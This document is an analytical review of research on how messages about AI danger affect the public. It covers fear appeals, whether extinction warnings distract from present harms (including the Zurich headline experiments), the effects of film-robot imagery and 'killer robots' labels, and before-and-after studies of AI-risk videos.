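Psychologists have studied frightening messages, mostly about health, for decades. These messages, called fear appeals, describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants in total. It compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder message or none.

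The average effect was *d* = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. This means a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message had about a 58% chance of being closer to its recommendation than a randomly chosen person who did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. But in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05, with a wide interval from −0.34 to 0.24).

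Fear appeals worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which tells people that they can carry out the recommended action or that it will work. The average effect was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without one. Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended doing something once (0.43) than when they recommended doing it repeatedly (0.21). If the same holds for AI, a warning about extinction might work better when it asks people to sign a petition and explains how that could help. These comparisons are between different studies, so the messages may also have differed in other ways.

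The meta-analysis includes a more direct test of the claim about death, because 89 of the studies used messages that mentioned it. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, the average effect was 0.16 for messages that mentioned death and 0.34 for those that did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted two effects as different only if their confidence intervals did not overlap, and these overlap slightly (0.04 to 0.27 and 0.25 to 0.44). A direct comparison of the two averages is less strict and gives a p value of about 0.02. However, this is one of many comparisons in the study, and Tannenbaum and colleagues report that a second method of analysis supported their conclusions.

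Mentioning death may therefore weaken a message at first, but even these messages had a positive effect on average. Terror management theory also predicts that they work better after a delay, once people's initial defences have faded. If so, a forced-choice test that measures only immediate reactions would underestimate the effect of messages about extinction. The evidence for a stronger delayed effect is weak. Messages that mentioned death did have a larger effect when researchers waited to measure it, at 0.79 after one to 14 days and 0.35 after more than 14 days. But these averages come from only five and 14 samples respectively, and Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the data did not support the prediction.

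Health research may be a poor guide to AI, because no individual can prevent an AI catastrophe the way a smoker can quit. Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society, with an average effect of 0.24. Studies of fear appeals also usually compare them with a milder message or none, whereas this test compared extinction messages with other warnings, some of them about children. A message about extinction could therefore work much better than no message and still work less well than one about jobs.

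### From preference to action

Trippenbach and colleagues go further than their test allows when they call existential risk messages "ineffective". A forced-choice test has no control group, so it cannot show whether any of the 18 messages changed anyone's views. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are better suited to that question.

Respondents also did not have to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a trial that came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. This supports the American test's low ranking of extinction but not its top ranking of jobs, though that test did not include the environment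 among its six themes. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but this overall figure does not show which harm produced the most signatures.

The post also shows how the psychological case changes as campaigners repeat it. It credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that extinction gives people no hero or victim to care about, but that is not one of their three explanations. It also cites Seismic as reporting that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while the paper describes such concern as steady at around 60%.

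Seismic's stated purpose is to create urgency about AI and encourage action. Three months before the message test, it was already promoting relationships and jobs as the issues that would move people. Its staff also helped write the messages. But Trippenbach and colleagues believe that the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

They hope that pressure over familiar harms will produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to mandatory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies, though they acknowledge that it could equally end with age limits for chatbots. Travis M. found that people who worry about one AI issue tend to worry about others, but this does not show that raising concern about jobs would raise concern about extinction. A campaign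 could also mention both. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a summary of focus groups, recommends starting with current problems and ending with catastrophe. A message test cannot show whether it is candid to lead with jobs when extinction is the main worry.

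## Whether headlines about extinction distract from present harms

Some critics object instead that warnings of extinction draw concern away from present harms. This claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, became common in the summer of 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement.

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, gives two reasons for concern about talk of AI doomsday. First, the idea of an all-powerful machine pushes countries to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Second, company executives and technologists come to dominate the debate, and other communities are left out. Both could be true even if readers worried about bias as much as before.

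Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender list harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). They accuse company laboratories of steering regulators towards "imaginary scenarios" and urge both regulators and the public not to be misled. The bioethicist Jecker (2024) blames the "headline-grabbing nature" of existential risk for diverting attention from questions such as how to share the benefits of AI fairly.

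Critics who say that headlines about extinction distract from present harms are making two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that people who read about extinction will worry less about bias or job loss. The second is that legislators, funders and newsrooms will spend less time and money on those problems. Experiments on ordinary readers can test only the first claim.

### The idea of a limited stock of worry

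The claim about individuals draws on an older idea from psychology, the "finite pool of worry". According to this idea, people can only worry so much, so a new fear displaces an old one. Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004), in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, credit the idea to Linville (1991) and describe an early test with 14 farmers in Argentina.

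The farmers planned the crops for a typical farm twice, once without a seasonal forecast and once with a forecast of a very dry spring. Only the forecast changed between the two rounds. In each round, they rated four worries from 0 to 10.

| Worry | Without forecast | With forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Politics | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Prices of seed, fertiliser and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
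| Prices of crops at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Total | 28.9 | 31.3 |

Hansen and colleagues took the fall in political worry as a sign of a finite pool of worry. But the evidence for that fall was weak (p = 0.10), and worry about input prices rose by 1.8 points, twice as much as worry about the climate did. If the farmers' pool of worry were fixed, the total would have stayed the same, but it rose by about 8%. In their summary, Hansen and colleagues mention the political result but not the one for input prices.

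Other early support came from polls that made people choose one issue. Grist (2010), an environmental news site, described research in California in which fewer residents named the environment as the most important policy issue when their county's unemployment rate rose. But a resident who switched from the environment to jobs may have been just as worried about the environment as before.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. Their average rating of its seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale (*d* = 0.09). After three months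 of lockdown, 55% called climate change a bigger threat to the future of the world than COVID-19, and 33% said the opposite.

People did seem to pay less attention to climate change during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Elke Weber, who had helped run the Argentine test, found a similar pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The researchers concluded that attention to threats may be finite, but that there is limited evidence that worry is.

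Limited attention could still reduce worry indirectly. The University of Colorado Boulder reported in 2020 that the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and colleagues had found that people see an environmental risk as more frightening, and more worth reducing, when they focus on it even briefly. A danger that drops out of the news might therefore seem less serious after a while, though the British survey found little sign of this in the first months of the pandemic.

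Some psychologists expect worry about one threat to spill over into worry about others, rather than draw on a finite pool. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) describes this idea as affect generalization. The farmers' growing concern about input prices fits it, as does the positive relationship that Sisco and colleagues found between worry about COVID-19 and worry about climate change. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of stress among young people, calls the record mixed and cites studies in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts. Worry about AI could also behave differently from worry about the climate, since extinction and biased software are both concerns about the same technology, and a reader who comes to distrust that technology may well distrust it on both counts.

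### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly tested the claim about individuals. They ran three experiments in 2024: Study 1 in February with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. No one took part in more than one study.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about existential risk from AI, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would see different content in a similar tone.

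Five short items in a row about one kind of danger resemble a listicle without numbers. But a typical list of AI dangers mixes extinction with present harms such as job losses and deepfakes, and nobody in these experiments read about both, so the results can't show how readers divide their attention when both appear on the same page.

The extinction headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. When Study 3 used a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and the p value for that result went from 0.04 to 0.25 after correction.

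If the extinction headlines had also distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how the headlines affected these ratings.

| Question about present harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Raw p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
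| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are increases, including the only one that remains significant after correction. In Study 3, people in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

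The exception is the impact question, which asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, with a corrected p value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This could be a sign of distraction, since a biased hiring tool may seem minor next to human extinction. Study 3 did not replicate the result.

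The two impact results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so differences between the studies may help explain the gap. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while all of those in Study 3 were American. Each person in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while everyone in Study 3 rated all of the statements. The fall may also have been due to chance. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points.

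The rises also have more than one possible explanation. Worry about extinction may have spread to present harms, as affect generalization would predict. But headlines about machines that escape human control also depict AI as very powerful, and a reader who believes them could reasonably conclude that AI can do more harm of every kind, without feeling more worried. Since the control group read nothing, some of the effect might also come from reading five items about AI, whatever their content. Comparing the extinction group with the group that read about benefits would help separate these explanations.

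### What the experiments can rule out

Hoes and Gilardi state their conclusion more strongly in their title than in their results section. In the title, they write that warnings about existential risk "do not distract" from immediate harms, but in the results they report no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes is more cautious still in the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025), saying only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The two weaker claims describe the data better, because a test that finds no effect may have missed a small one.

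How small can be worked out roughly from the published figures. For the impact question in Study 3, the effect was 0.11 and the raw p value 0.45. A p value of 0.45 corresponds to an effect about 0.76 times its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. So

standard error = 0.11 / 0.76 ≈ 0.145

95% confidence interval = 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.145 ≈ −0.17 to 0.39

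The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of almost 0.4. The same calculation for the likelihood question gives an interval from about −0.2 to 0.3. Taken alone, Study 3 is good evidence against a large distraction effect immediately after reading, though it cannot rule out a fall of 0.1 points. It also makes the 0.42-point fall in Study 2 look doubtful.

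To rule out a meaningful distraction, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a fall would matter, then check that the whole interval excludes falls of that size or larger. Study 3 would easily pass on both questions with a limit of half a point, but it would fail with a limit of a tenth of a point, which would require a much larger sample.

The correction for 69 hypotheses also makes it easier to reach the reassuring conclusion that extinction headlines don't distract from present harms, because it sets a stricter threshold for finding an effect. Without the correction, Study 2 would count as clear evidence that the headlines make present harms seem less serious, and Study 1 would count as equally clear evidence that they make AI seem more capable of causing those harms.

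Hoes and Gilardi also describe present harms as people's "top priorities", but separate ratings do not measure priority. Across the three studies they recorded 19 outcomes, including a ranking of the risks, the signing of a petition for responsible AI development, support for AI policies and the importance of other societal issues. The article's main text discusses only capability, likelihood and impact. The ranking relates more directly to the critics' fear. The question about other issues concerns a different kind of distraction, in which AI draws concern away from problems such as climate change.

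Each participant saw the headlines once and answered immediately. If attention is the limited resource, as the pandemic studies suggest, distraction would take longer to appear. It would begin when people who keep reading about extinction stop clicking on stories about biased software, and an experiment that shows them five headlines cannot detect that.

The question remained open in late 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published in September, describes it as contested and cites Hoes and Gilardi as the evidence against distraction at the individual level. A useful replication would show people mixed lists, some that include extinction and some that don't, and question them again a few weeks later.

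### Agendas, money and expertise

Critics can accept all the findings of the Zurich experiments and still argue that extinction dominates discussions where AI policy is made. The same review cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms. Bender still argues that talk of extinction is a distraction. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), which quotes a BBC article from May, she says that companies tell people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

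Institutions have something like a finite pool of attention. If a legislative committee can hold 20 hearings a year and gives four of them to extinction from AI, it has 16 left for all other topics. Those four could take the place of hearings on biased software, but they could equally take the place of hearings on broadband. Alarm about AI might also lead the committee to hold more hearings on both extinction and present harms, leaving fewer for topics unrelated to AI.

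*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophy paper, breaks the institutional argument into steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development then made people more worried about extinction. Another step is that hype draws effort away from present harms, but the paper argues that this does not follow automatically. The paper acknowledges that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of extinction made them prominent. It also notes that companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

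Events in autumn 2023, when the distraction argument was at its height, offer evidence both for and against it. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Days later, the British government's AI Safety Summit devoted three of its four discussions of risk to misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and one to harms to society. The organisers explained that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That same week, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, much of it on present harms.

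None of this shows what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. The foundations might have given more, or had less reason to act. Counting hearings or grants before and after the May 2023 statement would not settle the question, because the boom that followed ChatGPT increased interest in every AI problem. A better test would give randomly chosen legislative staff a briefing that either mentions extinction or omits it, then ask them to divide a fixed budget among AI harms and unrelated problems. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and one prominent proponent of the distraction argument, has abandoned it. He praised the Zurich study and said he had been wrong about both policy and public opinion, because campaigners on present harms and on catastrophic risks had often benefited from each other's work.

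Many who take extinction seriously see no need to choose between discussing it and discussing present harms. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argue that people should talk about present harms too. The philosopher Huw Price argues similarly in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the Nature editorial. Price accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks this is a reason to study both kinds of risk together, since rules made for today's systems will constrain what governments can do about later ones. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) also take risks on every time scale seriously, but they consider ideas such as superintelligence a poor basis for governing AI and would concentrate on holding accountable the people who build and use AI.

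Whether attention to extinction is a distraction at all depends on how likely extinction is. Price's rule is that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a crude benchmark he takes commercial aviation, with roughly 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year:

3 / (100,000 × 365) ≈ 1 in 12 million

Price rounds this to one in 10 million and argues that we should accept no higher risk from a technology that could end the species. AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is about 500,000 times that. Someone who believes the estimate would not see a few hearings on extinction as a distraction from the real problem. Hanna and Bender do not believe it, and a survey of what the public worries about is not evidence for or against it.

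## Film robots and the phrase "killer robots"

News outlets often illustrate stories about AI danger with robots from films. In May 2014 diplomats met at the United Nations to discuss autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Wall Street Journal covered the meeting under the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" with a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used an image from *The Terminator*, according to Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor*. Campaigners for a ban on these weapons also call them "killer robots".

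Many people who work on the subject assume that images of film robots shape opinion. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, as wondering whether people would fear these weapons at all if science fiction had not prepared them to. Others complain that film robots make a serious subject look silly, or give people the wrong idea of what AI is. To test whether film robots mislead people in this way, researchers would have to ask them what they think AI is, because a survey that measures only fear or support cannot show it.

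### An experiment with pictures and text

In March 2020, Bingaman and colleagues at the University of Delaware surveyed 1,936 American adults from the AmeriSpeak probability panel to test whether pictures change support for AI. Everyone read a definition of AI that mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves". Each person then saw one of four texts and one of four sets of pictures, both chosen at random.

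The "social progress" text was a sentence about how AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. The "Pandora's box" text was a sentence about how AI brings dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Other respondents read both sentences or neither. The pictures showed voice assistants (an Amazon Echo Dot and Apple's Siri logo), two personal robots, or film villains. The villains were Ultron, a Terminator and the logo of Skynet, the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the Terminator films. A fourth group saw no pictures. This made 16 combinations, with about 120 people in each.

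Respondents then answered questions about developing AI, funding AI research with public money and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues averaged the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

| Text | Average support |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| None | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Scores differed significantly only between people who read the progress text and people who read the Pandora's box text (*d* = 0.17). Neither group's scores differed reliably from those of people who read no text. The Pandora's box text also mixes everyday disruption with extinction, so the experiment cannot show which of the two put people off.

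Pictures had no significant effect on average (p = 0.25), but their effect depended on the accompanying text, which statisticians call an interaction. In a made-up example, pictures of film villains lower support by 0.2 points beside the Pandora's box text but raise it by 0.2 beside the progress text, perhaps because real AI looks harmless by contrast. The average effect is zero, even though the pictures changed support in both groups.

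In the actual results, support was highest among people who saw the progress text with Alexa and Siri (2.70) and lowest among those who saw the Pandora's box text with Skynet and Ultron (2.22). Without an interaction, the text and the pictures would each add a fixed amount. The two texts differ by 0.18 points on average. The published statistics imply that voice assistants and film villains differ by at most about 0.12 points, averaged over all the texts. So

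largest gap without an interaction ≈ 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30

actual gap = 2.70 − 2.22 = 0.48

The actual gap probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 averages. With about 120 people behind each average, those two would typically differ by almost 0.3 points by chance alone. The test of the interaction uses all 16 combinations and gives a p value of 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the interaction accounts for only about 1% of the variation in people's answers.

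Bingaman and colleagues suggest that accompanying text helps people decide what a picture implies about AI. A picture of the Terminator without text might remind one person of a danger and another of a film they enjoyed.

### Testing the label on the public

Carpenter, the political scientist who described the coverage of the UN meeting, used a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans to test whether the phrase "killer robots" frightens people. She reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. One question mentioned "lethal robots" to half of the respondents and used dry military language for the rest. Another used "killer robots" for one half and "autonomous weapons" for the other. The wording made almost no difference. A majority opposed the weapons either way, and nearly 40% of all respondents were strongly opposed. A majority also supported a campaign to ban them.

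Groups of 500 are too small to reveal a slight effect. If about half of each group opposed the weapons, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.06

or six percentage points. Strong opposition was also common already, which left less room for a frightening name to increase it.

Carpenter and Kevin Young later published a fuller analysis, which they summarise on the political science site Good Authority. It also covers a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and may use the same survey, so it is not necessarily independent evidence. Respondents said which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered this question before the ones about weapons, so they had just been reminded of the films, and half answered it afterwards.

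Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the public as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was even stronger if they had received the reminder. Only the second finding is experimental, because Young and Carpenter controlled who received the reminder but not who had watched the films. The reminder's effect appeared only among the most devoted viewers, a small part of the sample, so it needs replication.

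Arguments about the weapons seem to matter more than their name. Michael Horowitz reported in Duck of Minerva (2016) that public support rose when he presented autonomous weapons as more necessary.

The label did seem to attract journalists. Carpenter's conversations with campaigners suggested that this had always been its main purpose. Media attention could put the weapons on the political agenda even if the phrase frightens nobody. But the phrase could also make the subject easier to dismiss. The disarmament group Project Ploughshares complains in *The ‘Black Mirror’ spectre and autonomous weapons* that people often use the Terminator scenario to brush aside important questions about human control. If those people were diplomats, a survey of the public would not detect this.

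### What surveys of science-fiction viewers can show

The gap between heavy and light viewers is a correlation, and other surveys have found different ones. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) resurveyed 1,205 people from the Delaware picture experiment about six months later. Science-fiction viewing on its own predicted neither support for AI nor a change in support. In the first survey, 11% of the 1,936 respondents mentioned science fiction when asked what AI first brought to mind, but only 35 named the Terminator or Skynet. Participants in later focus groups also named films unprompted.

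Viewing did predict a change when combined with other habits. The table shows the support that the researchers' statistical model predicts for the second survey, again on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Other habit | Rarely or never watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely or never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
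| Talks about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science-fiction fans who followed the news became more supportive, while those who often talked about technology became less supportive. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly positive news coverage made menacing films seem far-fetched, whereas people dwelt on the frightening ones in conversation. They had predicted the news result but not the direction of the conversation result. All the combinations together explained less than 1% of the variation in later support.

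*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 Americans. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. Of those who thought entertainment depicted AI realistically, 24% believed this, compared with 19% of those who thought the depictions were unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report a significant relationship, but a direct comparison of these two groups gives a p value of about 0.2.

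Among people who were either optimistic or pessimistic about the future of AI, 83% of those who found AI on screen realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who found it unrealistic. This is hard to explain if films simply frighten the people who believe them.

Science-fiction viewers are not consistently wary of other technologies either. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of technology for uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable.

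Even a consistent correlation would not show that films cause an attitude. People who already distrust machines may choose films that confirm their suspicions. An interest in technology could also lead people both to watch science fiction and to form opinions about weapons. Suppose, to invent a case, that films have no effect at all and a population looks like this:

| Interest in technology | People | Heavy viewers | Share opposed to autonomous weapons |
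|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60 | 70% |
| Low | 100 | 20 | 40% |

Then

opposition among heavy viewers = (60 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.4) / 80 = 62.5%

opposition among light viewers = (40 × 0.7 + 80 × 0.4) / 120 = 50%

Heavy viewers are 12.5 percentage points more opposed, although no film changed anyone's mind. Researchers can adjust for interest in technology if they measured it, but not for a cause they did not think of. Questioning people twice, as Brewer and colleagues did, helps establish that viewing came before the change in attitude, but it does not rule out a third factor that caused both.

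Randomly assigning people to read or watch something would rule this out. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones, 2018) describes experiments in which dystopian fiction shifted political attitudes. That makes it plausible that films about AI can change attitudes to AI, but it doesn't show that they do.

### Newer experiments on robots, trust and risk

The Delaware experiment and the killer-robot experiment both predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Both used still pictures or words, not video. People who now use a chatbot every day may pay less attention to film robots when they think about AI, or they may find the Terminator more believable because the chatbot is so capable.

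Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, tested a similar combination of text and cues in Germany in August 2025. In one experiment, 862 people read a news-style article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Each version emphasised either progress or risk, and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic (human-like), as precise and objective (machine-like), or as neither.

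The table shows how each version changed trust in the AI on a seven-point scale, compared with the risk article that had neither description. The figures are for readers with average attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it.

| Description of the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +0.43 |
| Human-like | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Machine-like | +0.48 | +0.43 |

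The machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points in the risk article but not in the progress article. In the Delaware experiment, by contrast, support was highest when a positive text appeared with friendly pictures. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that a reassuring description matters most to readers who have just learned about risks.

In their other experiment, 868 people read an article about AI that emphasised either progress or risk, then chatted with one of two chatbots. "Kai" had a human avatar and a warm manner, while "InfoBot" had a picture of a chip and a concise, factual manner. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai, by 0.54 points, but did not trust it more. The effect of the design did not depend on which article they had read.

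Neither experiment used a menacing cue, so neither repeated the pairing of Skynet with a warning. The quality of the answers may also be poor, because about three-quarters of respondents gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. The researchers had planned to exclude these respondents but relaxed the rule before analysing the data.

How human a machine looks can also affect trust. The review *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) describes experiments in which people trusted moderately humanlike robots less than those that looked either more or less human. This is the "uncanny valley", in which an almost human appearance makes people uneasy. Bingaman and colleagues deliberately chose personal robots that avoided it, so their results may not apply to eerier robots.

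Media framing can also change how people weigh the risks of robots against their benefits. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) compared positive and negative media framing of robots that work alongside people. Perceived risks and benefits contributed separately to people's overall judgement under positive framing but interacted under negative framing, where the weight of a risk depended on how large the benefit seemed.

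Most of these newer experiments measure reactions to a particular kind of machine. Someone could trust a friendly chatbot and still want governments to regulate AI strictly.

### The case against robot pictures

Pictures of robots could mislead people without frightening them. In *Better Images of AI*, a guide for people who choose or make illustrations, Dihal and Duarte (2023) argue that pictures of humanoid robots hide the responsibility of the people who build AI, because the machine seems to act of its own free will. Pictures of androids with guns give a false idea of what autonomous weapons look like, and those of white robots associate intelligence with white people. The guide also advises against glowing brains, streams of code and versions of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam* with a robot hand.

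Dihal and Duarte recommend pictures that show only what a system can actually do, include the people who make or use it, and match the specific technology. They also point out that an article about AI may not need a picture of AI. An article about AI in farming, for example, can show a farm.

Their advice comes from roundtables and workshops with over 100 experts, not from experiments on readers. The Delaware experiment measured support for AI, not understanding, so it does not settle the matter either. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, 37% of people described AI in one word as a robot or android. This fits the complaint that people confuse AI with robots but does not show that pictures caused the confusion.

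The rule that a picture should show only what AI can already do is hard to apply to articles about future dangers, because it leaves no way to depict human extinction or a loss of control. Dihal and Duarte say thoughtful-looking robots encourage unrealistic fears of imminent superintelligence and overshadow current concerns. Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously would dispute this, but could still agree that an android illustrates that risk poorly. The guide's description of AI as "highly specialised" is also out of date, since a single model can now write code, translate and solve maths problems.

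Film robots may be less common in the press than critics suppose. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) examined 818 images from articles about AI in six German print outlets in 2019 and 2022–23, and found that people were the dominant subject. The results may differ in other countries and in online outlets. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, the Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem criticises the "one-size-fits-all sci-fi fantasy" in pictures of AI. The journalist who interviewed her admits using such pictures, which seem a safe choice because AI is hard to depict.

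Campaigners have tried to make alternatives easier to find. The Better Images of AI project runs a free picture library, and AIhub's *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (2025) describes a 38-page guide to making new illustrations from archive material. But image generators have also made the old clichés easier to produce. Duarte says in Capacity Media's *AI's image problem* that YouTubers and bloggers now use these tools to make more varied versions of the same robots. Some invented a robot character for Google's Gemini because there were few official pictures, and the character spread so widely that even professionals mistook it for Google's own.

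## What videos about AI danger are known to change

The experiments on film robots used still pictures, short texts and chatbots. Much less research covers videos that warn about AI. One of the first groups to study them was the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to human survival.

### The Observatory's before-and-after studies

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the Observatory's first study, which Alexia Georgiadis wrote up from surveys in December 2022. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults on Prolific for ten surveys of 50 people each. Everyone in a survey watched the same video or read the same article about the dangers of AI. The three videos featured Elon Musk, the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings. The seven articles came from outlets such as Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper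 *Trouw*.

Before and after seeing a media item about AI danger, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of them ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time.

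Nobody in the study saw an unrelated video, so it is unclear how much of the rise the warnings caused. Answering a question about extinction can itself make people take the idea more seriously, and participants may also have added to the rise by giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The second row of this table is hypothetical.

| Group | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
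| Warning about AI | 13.5% | 20.3% | 6.8 points |
| Unrelated video | 13.5% | 16.5% | 3.0 points |

effect of the warning = 6.8 − 3.0 = 3.8 points

In that case, the warnings would account for only slightly more than half of the 6.8-point rise. If the comparison group's estimates had not changed, the warnings would account for all of it.

The Observatory also counted participants as more aware if their estimates rose, but recorded a fall as no effect. If 40 careless respondents out of 100 happened to raise their estimates and another 40 happened to lower theirs, the Observatory would count 40 successes and no failures. The change in the average estimate avoids this problem because the rises and falls cancel out.

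Videos raised the estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. If that is the plain difference between the two averages, then with 150 viewers and 350 readers

average rise for articles = 6.8 − 0.3 × 4.8 ≈ 5.4 points

average rise for videos ≈ 5.4 + 4.8 = 10.2 points

The difference is statistically significant, but it comes from only ten items, which varied in speaker, argument and length as well as medium. Three of the articles were from Dutch newspapers, while all the videos were in English. Readers of Otto's post disagreed about why the CNN video seemed to do so well. One credited Hawking's reputation, but another replied that most of the video is an interview with the author James Barrat, and that an article mostly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect.

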